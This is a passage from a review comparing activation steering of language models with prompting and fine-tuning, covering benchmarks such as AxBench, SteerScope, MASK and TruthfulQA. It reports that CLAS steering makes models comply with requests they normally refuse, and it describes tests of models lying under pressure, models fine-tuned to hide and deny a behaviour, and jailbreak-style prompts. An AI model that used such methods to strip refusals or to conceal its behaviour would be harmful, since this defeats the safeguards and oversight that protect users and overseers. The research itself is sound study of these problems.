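Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels could explain part of the SAEs' failure. Automatic labels tend to describe the particular words that activate a feature and miss broader ideas. In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up. They steered Gemma-2-9B with features they had labelled using tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, and scored the answers as in AxBench.

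For several forums, the steered model scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA had scored 0.60 and 0.58 on the 9B model, while SAEs had scored 0.19 and 0.14, so this is a three- or fourfold improvement for SAEs. The improvement also appeared in a layer and in forums that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used while developing the method. Prompting still did better overall. The SAEs scored almost as high as prompting on the concept score alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from less fluent or less relevant answers. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and doubt its usefulness in production.

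Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of training a LoRA on their own labels, which weakens the comparison. Labels such as "baseball" are simpler than many of AxBench's concepts, and prompting also scored higher with them than with AxBench's concepts, so LoRA might well have improved too.

Their pipeline also keeps only the 50 best feature-label pairs, from SAEs with about 131,000 features each. The results therefore show that some features steer well, but not that a developer will find a feature for the particular behaviour they want. AxBench tests the harder task of steering towards a concept chosen in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried their method on Llama-3.1-8B, but could not steer it well with the SAEs available for that model.

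Tuning the strength separately for each feature probably doesn't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the best strength for each concept, as Jørgensen and Hansen do. The more relevant change is that Jørgensen and Hansen compared strengths using 15 answers at a time, while AxBench used five. When most answers score zero, five are too few to show reliably which strength is best.

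The judge may also have scored the SAEs too low. A feature labelled "Spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave the output 0 for the concept. It also gave 0 when a feature labelled "training" made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the technical term for muscle growth. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that such errors favour one steering method over another.

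### SteerScope

A method can do well in AxBench while making a model worse at mathematics or more willing to help with dangerous requests, because the benchmark checks only for fluency and relevance. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds checks for such side effects in SteerScope, a test suite released in October 2026. It covers 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. Of its 15 metrics, one measures how strongly the answers express the concept, 11 measure side effects, one measures transfer to other languages, and two measure dependence on training data.

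The table shows results for English requests on 50 text concepts, except for full fine-tuning, which was tested on 13 to 15. The concept gain is how much the judge's concept score rises compared with the unsteered model, and the instruction loss is how much the score for relevance to the request falls. Both scores run from 0 to 2. The overall gain is the change in the harmonic mean, as in AxBench.

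| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: instruction loss | 2B: overall gain | 9B: concept gain | 9B: instruction loss | 9B: overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
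| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

On the 2B model, every method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also lost more relevance. Full fine-tuning lost six times as much as prompting. Difference in means increased concept expression by only a third as much as prompting and lost more than twice as much relevance.

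A-PSR had the highest overall gain on both models, so a steering method can now beat prompting on AxBench's measure. It is the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token method that steers every layer, and it learns from the same written instruction that the prompting baseline uses. An operator can then amplify what it has learned, and the best strengths were 2 on the smaller model and 2.5 on the larger one. The harmonic mean favours amplification because an otherwise perfect answer falls from 2 to 0 if it leaves out the concept, but only to 1.5 if it becomes loosely relevant.

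Yang and colleagues combine the side effects by dividing each loss by the length of its scale and averaging over all 11 metrics. For example, a loss of 0.48 in relevance, on a scale from 0 to 2, counts as 0.24, and if nothing else changed, the combined side effect would be 0.24/11, or about 0.02. A-PSR's combined side effect was 0.11 on the 2B model and 0.12 on the 9B model, equivalent to every metric worsening by 11 or 12% of its range. By this measure, no steering method on either model got more of the concept into the text than prompting did without also causing more side effects.

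Giving all 11 metrics equal weight is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method or strength both expressed the concept more strongly than prompting and had smaller side effects. That includes LoRA and full fine-tuning. When a few metrics received most of the weight, the figure fell to 88.6% on the 2B model and 92.1% on the 9B model, so a developer who cares about only one or two side effects has a reasonable chance of finding something better than prompting.

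Prompting is also not always the best choice, since a developer who needs the concept to be as prominent as possible may accept A-PSR's side effects. But rewording the instruction can have a similar result. SteerScope's second kind of prompting uses one fixed sentence that tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. On the 9B model, this sentence achieved a concept gain of 1.45, the highest of any method, with an instruction loss of 0.51. On the 2B model, it was worse than the tailored instructions on both measures.

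### Other languages and small training sets

Yang and colleagues also tested the methods on the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, without retraining or retuning. They divided each method's average overall gain in these languages by its gain in English. On the 2B model, prompting kept all of its English gain, LoRA and A-PSR kept 92%, full fine-tuning 68%, ReFT-r1 66% and difference in means 46%. The differences were smaller on the 9B model, where A-PSR kept 96%, prompting 95%, LoRA 94% and difference in means 88%.

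Most of the loss came from less fluent and less relevant text. With difference in means on the 2B model, the concept gain was 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the others, and the loss of relevance from 0.27 to 0.61. A steering strength that suits English can evidently be too high for Korean, at least in a small model. A developer who tests a vector in other languages only by checking for the concept would miss the drop in text quality.

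Prompting has an advantage when training data is scarce because it doesn't need any. Yang and colleagues cut the training set to 24 examples per concept and averaged the results over five random selections. On the 9B model, the overall gain was 0.91 for A-PSR, 0.21 for difference in means and only 0.09 for LoRA, compared with 1.06 for prompting. On the 2B model, LoRA gained more than difference in means, 0.39 to 0.03. So these results don't support a general rule that averaging works better than training when examples are scarce.

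A-PSR had a written instruction as well as the 24 examples, so its good result doesn't come from the examples alone. Yang and colleagues varied the number of examples from 6 to 144 on the 9B model and found that difference in means and HyperSteer reached a large share of their full effect with only a few. HyperSteer trains on many concepts together, so it sees many examples in total even when there are only a few for each concept. A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more examples to approach their best scores, but those scores were higher than the best score for difference in means.

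### Letting the context set the strength

The most favourable comparison with fine-tuning comes from Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. Their method, CLAS, first released in April 2026, replaces the fixed strength with one that it computes from each activation:

h + (c·h + b)v

The direction v comes from a probe. Gradient descent fits the vector c and the number b separately for each layer, using example answers. If c is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary steering with strength b. Otherwise, the strength depends on the activation, so the same direction can push different tokens opposite ways. For example, suppose v = (0, 1), c = (2, 0) and b = −1. An activation of (1, 0) gets a strength of 1 and moves to (1, 1), while an activation of (0, 0) gets a strength of −1 and moves to (0, −1).

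Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS with LoRA, ReFT and fixed-strength steering on 11 tasks. The prompts didn't mention the task. For instance, the model received a programming problem with no language specified, and the intervention had to make it answer in C++. Other tasks included translating into Chinese and French, reasoning step by step, avoiding repetition and using pompous vocabulary. Each method had ten example answers per task, which CLAS, LoRA and ReFT used for training and fixed-strength steering used to choose a strength. Average success rates on ten of the tasks, in per cent, were:

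| Model | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT | Fixed strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 | 75.1 |

CLAS had the highest average on every model except the smallest, though its lead over LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B is too small to be conclusive with 50 test prompts per task. The eleventh task was to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. CLAS succeeded on 65–88% of these, while LoRA and ReFT succeeded on at most 2%.

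CLAS and fixed-strength steering had slightly more supervision than LoRA and ReFT, because they also used 50 to 200 labelled prompts per task to find v. Hsu and colleagues reasonably point out that labelling a prompt is much less work than writing an answer. Still, the extra prompts probably explain much of CLAS's advantage over ReFT. The version of ReFT they used makes the same kind of edit as CLAS, but it has to learn the direction v from the ten answers, along with the rest of the edit.

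With more example answers, the advantage shrank or disappeared. With 100 answers per task, CLAS's average over all 11 tasks was about one point higher than LoRA's on Qwen and Llama-3.1-70B, but 4.5 points lower on Llama-3.1-8B and 7 points lower on Llama-3.2-1B. With 450 answers, CLAS was ahead on the three larger models, but LoRA's average had fallen by 1 to 7 points on all four. More data shouldn't make LoRA worse, so its training settings may not have suited the larger sets.

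A prompt that named the task did about as well as CLAS. Such prompts averaged 86.8% on Qwen and 55.9% on Llama-3.2-1B over the ten tasks in the table. CLAS did better on the other two Llamas, but largely because of one task, refusing toxic requests, where it succeeded 95–100% of the time and prompts only 44–54%. Prompts got the model to comply with requests it normally refuses at most 13% of the time. In this study, the case for steering is therefore clearest for behaviour that a model has learned to resist or doesn't reliably produce when asked.

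CLAS and fixed-strength steering used the same directions, so any difference in their results comes from the strength alone. Varying the strength made little difference for positive sentiment and pompous vocabulary, but it raised the average success rate over the four models from 42% to 76% for step-by-step reasoning and from 43% to 65% for translation. A fixed strength is evidently enough to change the tone of a whole answer, but not for tasks that need different words at different points.

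Hsu and colleagues had models return two edited versions of a text and an exact copy of it. CLAS made the first version negative and the second positive, and left the copy almost untouched. No fixed strength could do this, because a fixed α pushes all the text in the same direction. They compared CLAS only with fixed strengths here, although a developer could also just ask the model for one negative and one positive version.

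CLAS worked well even with random directions. At a fixed strength, steering along random directions mostly failed, averaging 32.0% on Qwen over all 11 tasks. When CLAS learned the strength, random directions averaged 72.4%, better than the 65.1% for the probe's directions at a fixed strength. The later layers can apparently respond to a well-timed signal along almost any direction. So CLAS working well with a direction called "translation" doesn't show that the model represents translation along it.

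### Why the rankings differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as steering. Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning because it learns from example answers by gradient descent, while Yang and colleagues class it as steering because it changes activations and leaves the weights unchanged. By Yang and colleagues' definition, a steering method, LoReFT, scores higher on AxBench than both LoRA and full fine-tuning, although the AxBench abstract ranks fine-tuning above steering.

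The number of layers edited also has a large effect. ReFT-r1, difference in means and SAEs edit a single layer in AxBench and SteerScope, while SteerScope's LoRA and LoReFT change four. Hsu and colleagues steer after every layer. SteerScope tests the effect directly by running Heyman and Vandeputte's method both at every layer and at layer 20 alone. On the 2B model, the overall gain was 0.95 with every layer and 0.32 with one. On the 9B model, it was 1.18 with every layer and 0.93 with one. Layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model but halfway through the larger one, so an edit there has far fewer later layers to influence in the smaller model. A poor score for a single-layer vector in these benchmarks may partly reflect the choice of layer.

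Studies also differ in how they set up LoRA. Yang and colleagues use rank 4 on the attention output in four layers, while Hsu and colleagues use rank 1 at the end of the feed-forward step. We can't tell from either result how well LoRA would do with thoroughly tuned settings. In SteerScope, LoRA's concept gain fell from 1.08 on the 2B model to 0.82 on the 9B model, where the learning rate was more than five times as high. The settings, rather than a limit of LoRA, could easily explain that drop.

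Steering methods also had the advantage of more settings in SteerScope, where most were tested at 14 strengths, while prompting and fine-tuning had one setting each. But an operator can vary a LoRA's strength too, by multiplying BA by any number before adding it to the weights. At half strength, LoRA might have kept most of its concept gain and lost less relevance. A fair comparison would plot a curve across strengths for both LoRA and steering, and test prompting with several instructions, some more insistent than others.

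Which weaknesses a test reveals depends on its tasks. Most of AxBench's concepts are irrelevant to the requests, so including the concept makes it harder to follow the instruction. Many of Hsu and colleagues' tasks don't have this conflict, because a C++ program is a good answer to a programming problem. This may be one reason fixed-strength steering does reasonably well in their study and poorly in AxBench. Making a customer-service assistant more formal is closer to getting a model to write C++ than to getting it to keep mentioning a bridge.

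### What small instruction-tuned models leave open

All the models in these comparisons were trained to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen note that this can make prompting seem an unfair baseline, though the models available to developers do have this training. The ranking could be quite different for models without it. In the earlier experiment with OPT-6.7B, for example, an instruction not to be toxic made the text more toxic.

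We also can't tell from these results how the comparison changes with model size. AxBench and SteerScope cover only two models from one family, both small and now old. Prompting improved with size in both studies, but so did A-PSR, by about the same amount. CLAS's advantage over LoRA was greatest, at 10.5 points, on Hsu and colleagues' largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. But ReFT was much closer behind, and their four models come from different families and generations, so this isn't good evidence of a trend.

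AxBench and SteerScope also leave longer use untested, since they judge the concept in single answers of at most 128 tokens, about a hundred words. Over many turns, an instruction at the start of a conversation might lose its influence, or a user might persuade the model to ignore it. A user can't persuade the model to ignore a vector added at every token, but the vector's effects can build up as the text gets longer. Ordinary AlpacaEval requests don't test for any of these problems.

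Small differences between methods depend on a judge whose scores are only moderately reliable. Yang and colleagues cite a check in which five people each rated 30 steered answers from AxBench. The judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, and people's ratings correlated with each other's at 0.57. The judge is therefore about as good as an extra human rater, but people often disagree about whether an answer includes a concept or merely touches on it.

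## Does steering make models more helpful, more honest and less toxic?

In several experiments, steering made models less toxic and less willing to lie, sometimes by a wide margin. There is little evidence that it makes them more helpful in general. Most experiments compare steering with an unsteered model or with other steering methods, and only a few include a fine-tuned model. The scores can also mislead, because a model can look honest by dodging the question or harmless by writing almost nothing.

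### TruthfulQA and inference-time intervention

The usual test of honesty has been TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions in 38 categories, such as conspiracy theories and logical fallacies. JAM's honesty classifier was trained on the same questions. In the multiple-choice version, a model scores a point if it gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. In the other version, the model writes an answer, and two fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 judge whether it is true and whether it is informative. Researchers multiply the two scores because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would otherwise count as perfectly truthful.

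Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from the observation that LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, seemed to know more than it said. Probes on its activations were about 40 percentage points more accurate at recognising true answers than the model was at giving them. To exploit this, they turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer, each labelled true or false, and trained one probe for every attention head. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% on held-out pairs. They kept only the heads with the most accurate probes and changed the output x of each one to

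x + ασv

where v is the truthful direction for that head and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along v. The σ gives the strength a natural unit. With α = 5, a head whose activations typically vary by 0.2 along v gets a push of 1, and a head that varies by 0.6 gets a push of 3.

Steering raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that had already been through instruction fine-tuning. It therefore added something that ordinary fine-tuning had not. But stronger steering made the answers less helpful, and Li and colleagues left users to choose the strength, α. The steering directions also came from TruthfulQA, the same benchmark used to measure the result. The improvement was smaller on three other data sets, so part of the gain probably reflects the kind of answer that TruthfulQA rewards.

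### Lying and being wrong

TruthfulQA marks a model wrong for repeating a popular myth, whether or not the model believes it. A model can therefore improve its score by learning more facts, without becoming more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from knowledge by first finding out what the model believes.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition that a program can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and add two related questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. If the replies agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. They then prompt the model with a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. An LLM judge extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the positions. A model that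 says 3% under pressure counts as lying if its neutral answers were 11%, and as honest but inaccurate if they were also 3%.

Across 27 models tested on the MASK benchmark, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). All 27 date from early 2025 or before, and according to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, only a few of their successors have published scores.

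Steering could raise a model's honesty score on MASK without making the model tell the truth more often. The score is the share of examples on which the model does not lie, and evasive replies don't count as lies. Suppose a model tells the truth on 40 of 100 examples, evades on 20 and lies on 40. Its score is 60%. If steering turns 30 of the lies into evasions, the score rises to 90%. Examples on which the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies either, so a vector that merely confused the model could also improve its score.

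Ren and colleagues tried two ways to make Llama-2 more honest. An instruction to be honest raised the score by 12.2 points on the 7B model and 8.8 on the 13B model, while LoRRA raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Neither came close to stopping the models from lying. LoRRA is a form of fine-tuning that imitates steering. It trains a LoRA until the activations h in later layers resemble h + αv, where v is the difference between the activations under honest and dishonest instructions. *Representation Tuning* (Ackerman, 2024) likewise trained honesty vectors into the weights of Llama-2-13b-chat and found an effect similar to adding them while the model generates text.

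### Spreading the push across layers

LoRRA is also the fine-tuned baseline in the most direct comparison on MASK. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, steer every layer, with a strength that is greatest at a central layer μ and fades on both sides:

α_l = exp(−(l − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here l is the layer and σ sets how widely the push spreads across layers. In a 32-layer model with μ = 16 and σ = 4, layer 16 gets the full strength of 1, layers 12 and 20 get 0.61, and layers 8 and 24 get 0.14. The direction at each layer is the first principal component of the differences between honest and dishonest examples.

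On Llama-3.1-8B this raised honesty from 20.8% to 38.0%. Three of the other models show how erratic the alternative, steering at one layer, can be:

| Model | No steering | One layer | Spread across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4% | 20.9% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9% | 40.7% | 32.9% |

Single-layer steering made both Qwen models less honest, but on Mistral it easily beat steering spread across layers. Spreading worked best on the other six models tested. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the researchers also tried distributing the same total strength evenly, at random or over a block of neighbouring layers, and all three did worse than the original distribution. The scores before steering are so low that they may count only openly honest replies, in which case evasion can't explain the gains.

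LoRRA also improved honesty on those two models, but by less than steering did. This is evidence for steering, but LoRRA is only one kind of fine-tuning. It learns to reproduce activations, and a LoRA trained on examples of honest answers might do better. Góral and colleagues also chose the steering settings using a quarter of MASK and reported the average over the whole benchmark, so the final score includes the examples they tuned on.

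### Correcting only the tokens that need it

Herbster and colleagues got a larger improvement with Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, by steering only some tokens. They trained a probe on 50 scenarios in which the model either admits or conceals a mistake. Let v be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and m the point along it where the boundary lies. If a token's activation h has a projection h·v of at least m, the method leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, one version moves the projection to a fixed target s, and the other reflects it across the boundary to 2m − h·v. If m = 1 and s = 4, the first version moves a token at −1 to 4, and the second moves it to 3. A token at 0.5 moves to 4 in the first version and to 1.5 in the second.

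The MASK score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the fixed target and to 75.5% with the reflection. Evasive replies could account for some of that increase, but two other tests are harder to pass by evasion. In AuditBench, developers fine-tune a model to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it, and an investigating agent has to identify that behaviour. The agent succeeded in about 80–90% of cases when it used this kind of steering, compared with about 40% when it used the original benchmark's honesty-steering tool. In the game Among Us, two impostors have to deceive the other players. When the researchers steered only the impostors, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the fixed target and to 80% with the reflection.

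The vector computed from the original model also worked after the model was fine-tuned on risky financial data, raising its MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%.

None of these experiments includes a model fine-tuned for honesty, and such training can also produce large gains. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports that general honesty fine-tuning raised honesty from 27% to 65% across five settings in which models say things they believe to be false. Herbster and colleagues acknowledge an earlier finding that steering elicits honesty only weakly and that fine-tuning works better. They attribute much of the gap to poorly chosen examples and layers. That is plausible, given how much the choice of layer changed the results for Qwen and Mistral, but they tested it only by improving the steering and did not fine-tune a model on the same data for comparison.

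### Toxicity scores

To measure toxicity, researchers usually have a model continue the beginnings of sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, then score the continuations with an automatic classifier, a separate model trained on human ratings of offensive text. The results depend on whether a study uses the 1,000 most toxic prompts or a random 1,000, and on whether it reports an average score or the share of continuations that count as toxic. They can also vary widely between classifiers, even on the same text. In one experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a small dedicated classifier labeled 4.17% of continuations toxic, while an LLM judge labeled 13.42% toxic.

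A low toxicity score also doesn't mean the text is any good. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with a method that combines the output probabilities of several model runs. On the most toxic prompts, the other method roughly halved the toxicity of Llama-2-7B, from 0.415 to 0.214, and beat every version of steering. But its perplexity was 174, compared with 6 for the unmodified model. Many of its replies were fragments such as "What?" and "Me too", which are rarely toxic but also rarely answer the prompt. Perplexity can reveal this failure but miss others, since repetitive text is easy to predict and can have low perplexity. A fair test needs a toxicity score, a fluency score and some check that the continuation is relevant to the prompt.

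Zhang and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model themselves, but they tested both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had fine-tuned to be a safe assistant. Their results therefore allow a rough comparison. Their method sizes each push with a probe, much as JAM does. The figures are average toxicity on the 1,000 most toxic prompts:

| Model | No steering | Best steering result |
|---|---|---|
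| Llama-2-7B | 0.415 | 0.349 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.181 | 0.088 |

Meta's fine-tuning reduced toxicity by 56%, and steering the original model reduced it by 16%. The comparison isn't fair, because Meta used far more data and computation than steering, which needed only about a hundred pairs of prompts to make its vector. The second row is more useful to a developer because it shows that the two methods can work together. Steering halved the toxicity that remained after fine-tuning. The best version raised perplexity on these prompts from 13.7 to 21.3, while a milder version reduced toxicity to 0.123 and lowered perplexity to 8.2.

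### Mapping one distribution onto another

A difference in means moves every activation by the same amount, which gives the steered activations the right average but not necessarily the right spread. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, correct both. Their method, Linear-AcT, treats each number in the activation separately and replaces its value a with

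T(a) = ωa + β

To find ω and β, a program lists the values of that number on toxic sentences and on harmless ones, sorts each list, and fits a straight line from the first to the second. For example, if the toxic values are 1, 2 and 3 and the harmless values are 4, 6 and 8, the line is T(a) = 2a + 2, which maps the toxic values exactly onto the harmless ones. Using the difference in means instead adds 4 to each toxic value, which gives 5, 6 and 7.

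The strength λ runs from 0 to 1 and mixes the old value with the new:

(1 − λ)a + λT(a)

With λ = 0.5, a value of 1 moves halfway to 4, becoming 2.5. When the aim is to remove a property, the program doesn't change values outside the range found in the toxic sentences, because the line is least reliable there. It also fits the layers in order, rerunning the model with the earlier layers already steered, so that each layer's line suits the activations it will receive.

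Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The perplexity in the table is that of the continuations, as measured with Mistral-7B:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: toxic (classifier) | Toxic (LLM judge) | Perplexity | Llama-3-8B: toxic (classifier) | Toxic (LLM judge) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17% | 13.42% | 6.68 | 5.80% | 15.00% | 5.68 |
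| Activation addition | 3.96% | 13.43% | 6.67 | 5.57% | 15.73% | 5.85 |
| Inference-time intervention | 0.74% | 5.36% | 7.44 | 1.60% | 6.53% | 6.17 |
| Difference in means | 0.54% | 4.10% | 7.59 | 1.38% | 5.60% | 6.36 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 4.14% | 7.99 | 1.35% | 6.68% | 6.28 |

On Gemma, Linear-AcT reduced toxic continuations from about 42 in 1,000 to about 6. The reduction was smaller as measured by the LLM judge, a factor of 3.2 instead of 7.5. Perplexity rose by 20% on Gemma and 11% on Llama, so the text became somewhat less natural but stayed coherent. This is good evidence that steering makes these models less toxic, and it is stronger than JAM's evidence, which comes mainly from one model.

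This result is weaker evidence for the idea behind Linear-AcT, because a plain difference in means did about as well. The researchers applied the difference in means with the same layer-by-layer procedure, which may be why it did so much better than activation addition. Matching the spread seems to help more with choosing the strength. When the researchers steered towards topics such as football, Linear-AcT worked best at about λ = 1, where 87% of sentences contained the topic. The difference in means needed a λ of about 2.5, and inference-time intervention needed about 5.

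Linear-AcT also raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 21.1% to 26.0% on Gemma and from 25.5% to 33.2% on Llama. The paper has no fine-tuned baseline for either property.

### Preference data and helpfulness

Researchers use comparisons between answers to measure helpfulness, because no list of correct answers can measure it. According to *Ultra-DPO* (2026), HH-RLHF contains 170,000 human preferences, and UltraFeedback, another widely used set, has 64,000 pairs. UltraFeedback also scores answers separately for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, according to *VRM* (2026). Developers use these sets for fine-tuning, often with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one.

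Evaluation works the same way, but with an LLM judge instead of people. On AlpacaEval, the judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and the win rate is how often it prefers the evaluated model's answers. A win rate of 50% means that the judge prefers each model equally often. Win rates from different papers are hard to compare because the reference models differ. *Ultra-DPO* uses the model before preference training, while *VRM* uses versions of GPT-4. Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so many papers add a second win rate that corrects for length.

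Fine-tuning on preference data raises these scores. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), DPO on UltraFeedback increased a model's AlpacaEval score from 8.3% to 15.5%, and another training algorithm raised it to about 65%. DPO also added 3.9 points on TruthfulQA. Linear-AcT's gains on TruthfulQA were at least as large, though on different models, so steering isn't obviously worse than fine-tuning on that benchmark.

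There is little evidence that steering makes models more helpful in general. JAM provides some, mainly on Llama. Herbster and colleagues compared steered and unsteered models on AlpacaEval and found that their fixed honesty and compassion vectors made answers worse. The reflecting method preserved quality best, which shows that it did little harm but not that it made the model more helpful. Steering did restore compassion in a model instructed to be dismissive, raising its score to between 71 and 78 out of 100. A compassionate reply is more helpful to a distressed user, but this result covers only one style of answer to one kind of request.

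Steering a model to be more helpful may be difficult because helpful replies vary so much. A helpful reply to a programming question has little in common with a helpful reply to someone in distress, so a vector averaged over both may not be useful. Adila and colleagues' results on instruction tuning suggest that edits to activations can handle this much variety if gradient descent fits them to enough examples. But researchers lack evidence that a simple vector, averaged from a few hundred examples, can do the same.

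### From a steering vector to a weight edit

The broadest comparison with fine-tuning comes from *Steer2Edit*, by Sun and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, who first released it in February 2026. Their method starts from a difference in means and uses it to decide which parts of the model to edit. A part is either one attention head or one neuron. Let W be the matrix through which a part writes to the residual stream, μ its average input, and v the steering vector for that layer, with length 1. The part's score is

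g = cosine of the angle between v and Wμ

which is positive if the part usually pushes towards the property and negative if it pushes away. The program then changes W to

W + λvkᵀ

where k is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. For an input x, this adds (k·x)λ times v. Since k·x is proportional to v·(Wx), the edit responds most to the inputs on which the part already contributes most along v. A positive λ amplifies that contribution and a negative λ reduces it. Astra's repair of the looping model was an edit of the same family.

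The size of λ depends on g. With a suitable choice of the method's two settings, for example, the rule is

λ = (sign of g) × max(|g| − 0.2, 0) / 0.3

A part with g = 0.35 gets λ = 0.5, one with g = −0.5 gets λ = −1, and one with g = 0.1 stays unchanged. Most parts therefore stay unchanged.

The safety test used harmful requests with added text designed to trick the model into complying. The researchers also gave Llama-2-7B-Chat about 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, to see whether it had simply begun to refuse everything:

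| Method | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.1% | 66.4% |

Steer2Edit distinguished the two kinds of request much better than steering did, but it also lowered average accuracy on three tests of mathematics, programming and common sense from 35.5% to 28.0%. The drop varied a great deal between models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals of harmful requests rose from 73.9% to 98.2% with almost no loss of accuracy, while on Llama-2-70B they rose from 66.6% to 97.0% and accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%.

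For truthfulness, the edit raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's TruthfulQA score from 40.3% to 53.1%, but accuracy on the other three tests fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. A high TruthfulQA score means little on its own, as one of the paper's control experiments shows. When the researchers removed the rule that leaves most parts unedited, the model scored 57.95% on TruthfulQA but got every question wrong on the other three tests. This version of TruthfulQA only checks whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than a false one. The false answers are common misconceptions, so a model that can no longer process language properly may stop favouring them.

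Steer2Edit's own gain is more credible because the model kept most of its abilities. The steering vector depends on which sample answers an LLM judge labels as truthful, but the gain persisted when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the first judge. The two judges' labels differed on 16% of the answers, and with the new labels the edited model scored 50.6% on TruthfulQA and 66.3% on the other tests.

The third aim was shorter reasoning, which concerns efficiency more than helpfulness. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average reasoning length fell from 6,675 tokens to 4,045, and it solved 89.7% of the problems. With a control edit that shortened the reasoning only to 6,389 tokens, the model solved 96.9%. The shorter reasoning therefore probably lowered accuracy by several percentage points, although the paper calls the accuracy comparable.

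Sun and colleagues then trained two baselines for each aim, one with full fine-tuning and one with a rank-one LoRA, on the examples of desired behaviour from the data used to make the steering vectors. Full fine-tuning made the models refuse more harmful requests, but it often made them refuse harmless ones too, and general accuracy dropped sharply, especially on Mistral-7B. It improved truthfulness modestly, again with some loss of accuracy, and shortened reasoning about as well as ordinary steering did. The rank-one LoRA had almost no effect on any of the three aims.

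This is a good argument for computing an edit instead of training one when a developer has only a small set of examples, but a weaker argument against fine-tuning in general. The baselines learned only from the good examples, while a difference in means also uses the bad ones, as DPO would have. Rank one is also the smallest possible LoRA, and some tasks in Adila and colleagues' experiments needed several separate directions. According to the paper, the limits of fine-tuning are most evident when data are scarce, and its data sets were small by design. We can't tell from its results how Steer2Edit would compare with a model fine-tuned on the tens of thousands of preference pairs that developers normally use.

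## What else changes when a model is steered or fine-tuned?

Steering or fine-tuning may fail to produce the intended effect on some inputs, or may produce the opposite effect. Either method may also change other behaviour unintentionally. An average score can hide both problems. Most of the evidence on reversed effects concerns steering, while researchers have documented unintended changes with both methods.

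### Inputs that move the wrong way

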